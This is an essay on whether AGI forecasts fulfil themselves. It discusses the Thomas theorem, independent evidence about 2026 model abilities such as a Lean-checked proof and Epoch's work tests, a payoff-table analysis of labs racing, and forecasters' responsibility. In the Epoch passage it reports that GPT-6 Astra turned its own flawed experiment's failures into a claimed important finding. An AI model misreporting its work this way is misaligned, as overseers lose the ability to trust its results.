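Step 5 also assumes that something with a social origin can't be real. In 1928 the sociologists William Isaac Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas wrote, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton called this a theorem and based his account of self-fulfilling prophecies on it. In one of his examples, a student is so sure she will fail an exam that she worries instead of studying, and she fails. Her mark is real even though fear caused it. Similarly, depositors in Merton's ruined bank can't get their savings back by proving that the rumour was false.

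O'Sullivan argues that the prophecy of AGI fulfils itself as money flows towards AGI and as researchers who might have worked on other kinds of AI join laboratories that scale up language models. If this is right, promoting AGI may make it more likely. Someone who accepts the argument can still think AGI unlikely, but only if they also think the money is going into a method that can't work, which is a technical claim that needs technical evidence.

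A belief can have real consequences that don't resemble what people believed, so the Thomas theorem doesn't show that AGI will arrive. Biggs compares bank runs with investment bubbles. Both end in financial ruin, which is what depositors in a run feared but the opposite of what investors in a bubble expected. Claims about AGI may already have had consequences unlike what they predicted. According to the Knight essay, such claims seem to have been one influence on the Trump administration's cuts to the federal bureaucracy. If so, they contributed to real cuts even though no AGI existed to take over the work.

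### Evidence that doesn't depend on the promoters

The Knight essay treats AGI as a myth but calls language models "a new material reality". By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about these models' abilities that people could accept without trusting the companies selling them.

Some of it came from the companies themselves. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Anthropic's shares had started trading that week and closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, so the company had a strong interest in impressive news. But Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. Linford (2026), in *A Riemann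 proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*, reports that mathematicians ran the code within hours and that it compiled, meaning that every step passed the check. A draft in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages, far too many for anyone to check by hand.

This evidence is independent because a false proof would have failed the check, however much Anthropic wanted it to pass. In the terms of the earlier example, the second probability is close to zero.

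OpenAI announced on 6 October that it had given a model about 4,000 open problems, and it published results on 372 of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of these, or about 156, came with a complete Lean certificate. Mathematicians had to read the rest to check them. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders could check many of the answers but learn little about how the model had found them.

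Mathematicians with no stake in OpenAI were impressed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two entirely different problems and called those solutions deeply creative. Even some hostile reactions support the results, because the critics took for granted that the work had been done. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes a statement in which a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI and objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expected the ideas in them to lead to some.

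There is also independent evidence that AI falls short of AGI. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard in November, including the two that led Epoch's index of test scores.

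In the previous round of tests, in October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this doesn't mean they could do two thirds of the job. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, a mistake serious enough that a manager would have sent the work back.

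But Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the institute now partly automates it. If testers remove the tasks that models pass, the models will keep failing every task in the test even as they take over more of the work.

The proofs and Epoch's grades are compatible, because a model can be far better than people at one kind of intellectual work and worse at another. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks people can do with a computer and so excludes most jobs. By the stricter definition, which requires matching people at nearly all intellectual tasks, AGI hadn't arrived by November 2026. But by then there was evidence besides promotion that it was approaching. Neither a proof in Lean nor a badly designed chart can show whether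 AGI would be dangerous.

### "It is coming regardless"

O'Sullivan's strongest criticism is of the claim that AGI is inevitable. Altman made a version of this claim in a 2015 email to Musk. O'Sullivan calls the constant repetition of such claims "the manufacture of inevitability", and thinks executives who say progress can't be stopped really mean that nobody can stop them. Merton gives an older example. Two governments believe war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the weapons they accumulate help to start the war.

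If forecasts partly cause AGI, its date depends on how people choose to respond to them. It then makes no sense to say that AGI will arrive by 2028 whatever anyone does, or to dismiss the forecasts as mere talk, since they affect the date. Even if forecasts had no effect, the date would still depend on budgets and laws. Someone will very probably build AGI eventually, but a government deciding what to do next year would learn much less from that than from a claim about 2028.

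The usual reply is that competition leaves each laboratory little choice. O'Sullivan treats this as an excuse, in which each company justifies its speed by pointing to a less careful rival. It could be an excuse and also be true. Suppose two laboratories can each pause or race, and each values the results as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 4 | 0 |
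| We race | 3 | 2 |

Both laboratories would most like to pause together. Let q be the probability that one laboratory assigns to the other pausing. Pausing is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Pausing is better only if q is above two thirds. If each laboratory thinks the other has an even chance of pausing, both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that its doubts were justified. They would act differently if each could verify the other's promise to pause.

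Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3q, which is more than 4q for every possible value of q. Each laboratory races even if it is certain that the other will pause, so reassurance doesn't help. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example with a law that penalizes racing. The laboratories have little choice in this case, but governments can still choose whether to pass such a law. If the governments are also competing, they may have to act together.

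There is some reason to think the first case is closer to the truth for at least part of the industry. Amodei has called for a slowdown, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic have supported shared limits. But a laboratory can easily say that it would pause if everyone else did, and none has yet had to keep such a promise. Merton thought that a vicious circle of this kind ends only when people give up the belief that started it, and he doubted that goodwill or education alone could bring this about. Inspections might, by giving each side a reason to change its mind about the other.

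### Was the forecaster right?

Suppose a forecaster says in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2030. Investors believe her, their money speeds up the research, and AGI arrives in 2030. If she had kept quiet, it would have arrived in 2034.

Her forecast was true because it was about a date and she gave the correct one, but her reasons may still have been false. Biggs describes an operation for angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain. It seemed very successful at relieving the pain until researchers compared it with sham surgery and found that it had no physical effect. Surgeons who told patients that they would feel better were often right, but they were wrong if they said this was because the operation repaired something.

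Whether she was justified depends on what she knew in 2026. If she had worked out how investors would react and allowed for it, she had good grounds for saying 2030. If she thought the laboratories would get there by 2030 without any extra money, her estimate was four years off and her forecast came true by luck. Her success is then poor evidence for her next forecast, especially if it concerns something investors can't buy, such as whether AGI will do what its developers want. She can't have been wildly wrong about the technology, though, for the same reason that an arbitrary option formula couldn't have made itself accurate.

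Being right also doesn't clear the forecaster of responsibility. Biggs gives the example of police who expect violence from an unruly crowd and attack it, provoking the crowd to fight back. The police predicted the violence correctly, but if the crowd would otherwise have gone home, they are also largely to blame for it. The forecaster is less to blame than the police because she only published an opinion. The investors and laboratories who acted on it could have done something else, so most of the responsibility is theirs. Her share is larger if she had a lot of influence and could foresee how people would use the forecast. It is smaller if the warning also gave people time to prepare, since her silence would have done harm too. A small research group whose forecasts hardly move the date has almost no responsibility. The head of a laboratory who announces a date, raises money on it and spends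 that money trying to meet it is responsible as a builder, however we judge the forecast.

A forecast can also have merit even if it turns out to be false. If Lifland and colleagues persuade governments to halt development, their forecast of 2027 will be wrong, and they will be penalised under a scoring rule even though they got the result they wanted.

### Publishing forecasts more responsibly

Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, suggest dividing a promise about a new technology into three claims and checking whether each is plausible. The claims are that the technology will work, that people will use it as intended, and that the result will be good. Their example is a chip that was supposed to let men test their fertility at home. In the laboratory, its developers didn't think it accurate enough to replace the decisive hospital tests. Lucivero and colleagues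 therefore recommend visiting laboratories, where researchers discuss doubts that they leave out of press releases, and asking doctors and patients whether they would use the device as its designers imagine. For a promise that AGI will cure most diseases by 2035, the same method would mean asking biologists what intelligence alone can discover, asking regulators how fast they could approve the drugs, and asking who could afford them.

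Lucivero and colleagues themselves discuss the objection that plausibility depends on the audience. They answer that comparing several audiences exposes the assumptions of each. This helps less when all the audiences share an assumption. The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought one of the results OpenAI published in October was "complete science fiction". A few years earlier, a panel of mathematicians might well have rejected a forecast of that result.

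Forecasters can also state which parts of a forecast depend on policy, as Lifland and colleagues partly do, and publish a separate date for each policy so that readers can see how much the choice matters. But readers tend to forget these conditions. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls a similar mistake the "if and then" fallacy, in which a writer supposes that a technology might exist, discusses its consequences, and ends up treating it as something that will exist. Many people who remember the title *AI 2027* have probably forgotten the forecasters' doubts about the date.

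Finally, forecasters can disclose what they stand to gain. Readers of a forecast about AI spending would want to know whether its author runs a fund that has bet on data centres or owns shares in an AI lab. But nearly everyone who knows the technology well has some interest in it, including sceptics with books to sell. Readers may also treat a disclosed interest as a refutation, which would repeat the argument from promotion. Someone who distrusted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Anthropic's shares had just gone on sale would have been wrong to dismiss it, and could have confirmed that it was correct by running the Lean code.
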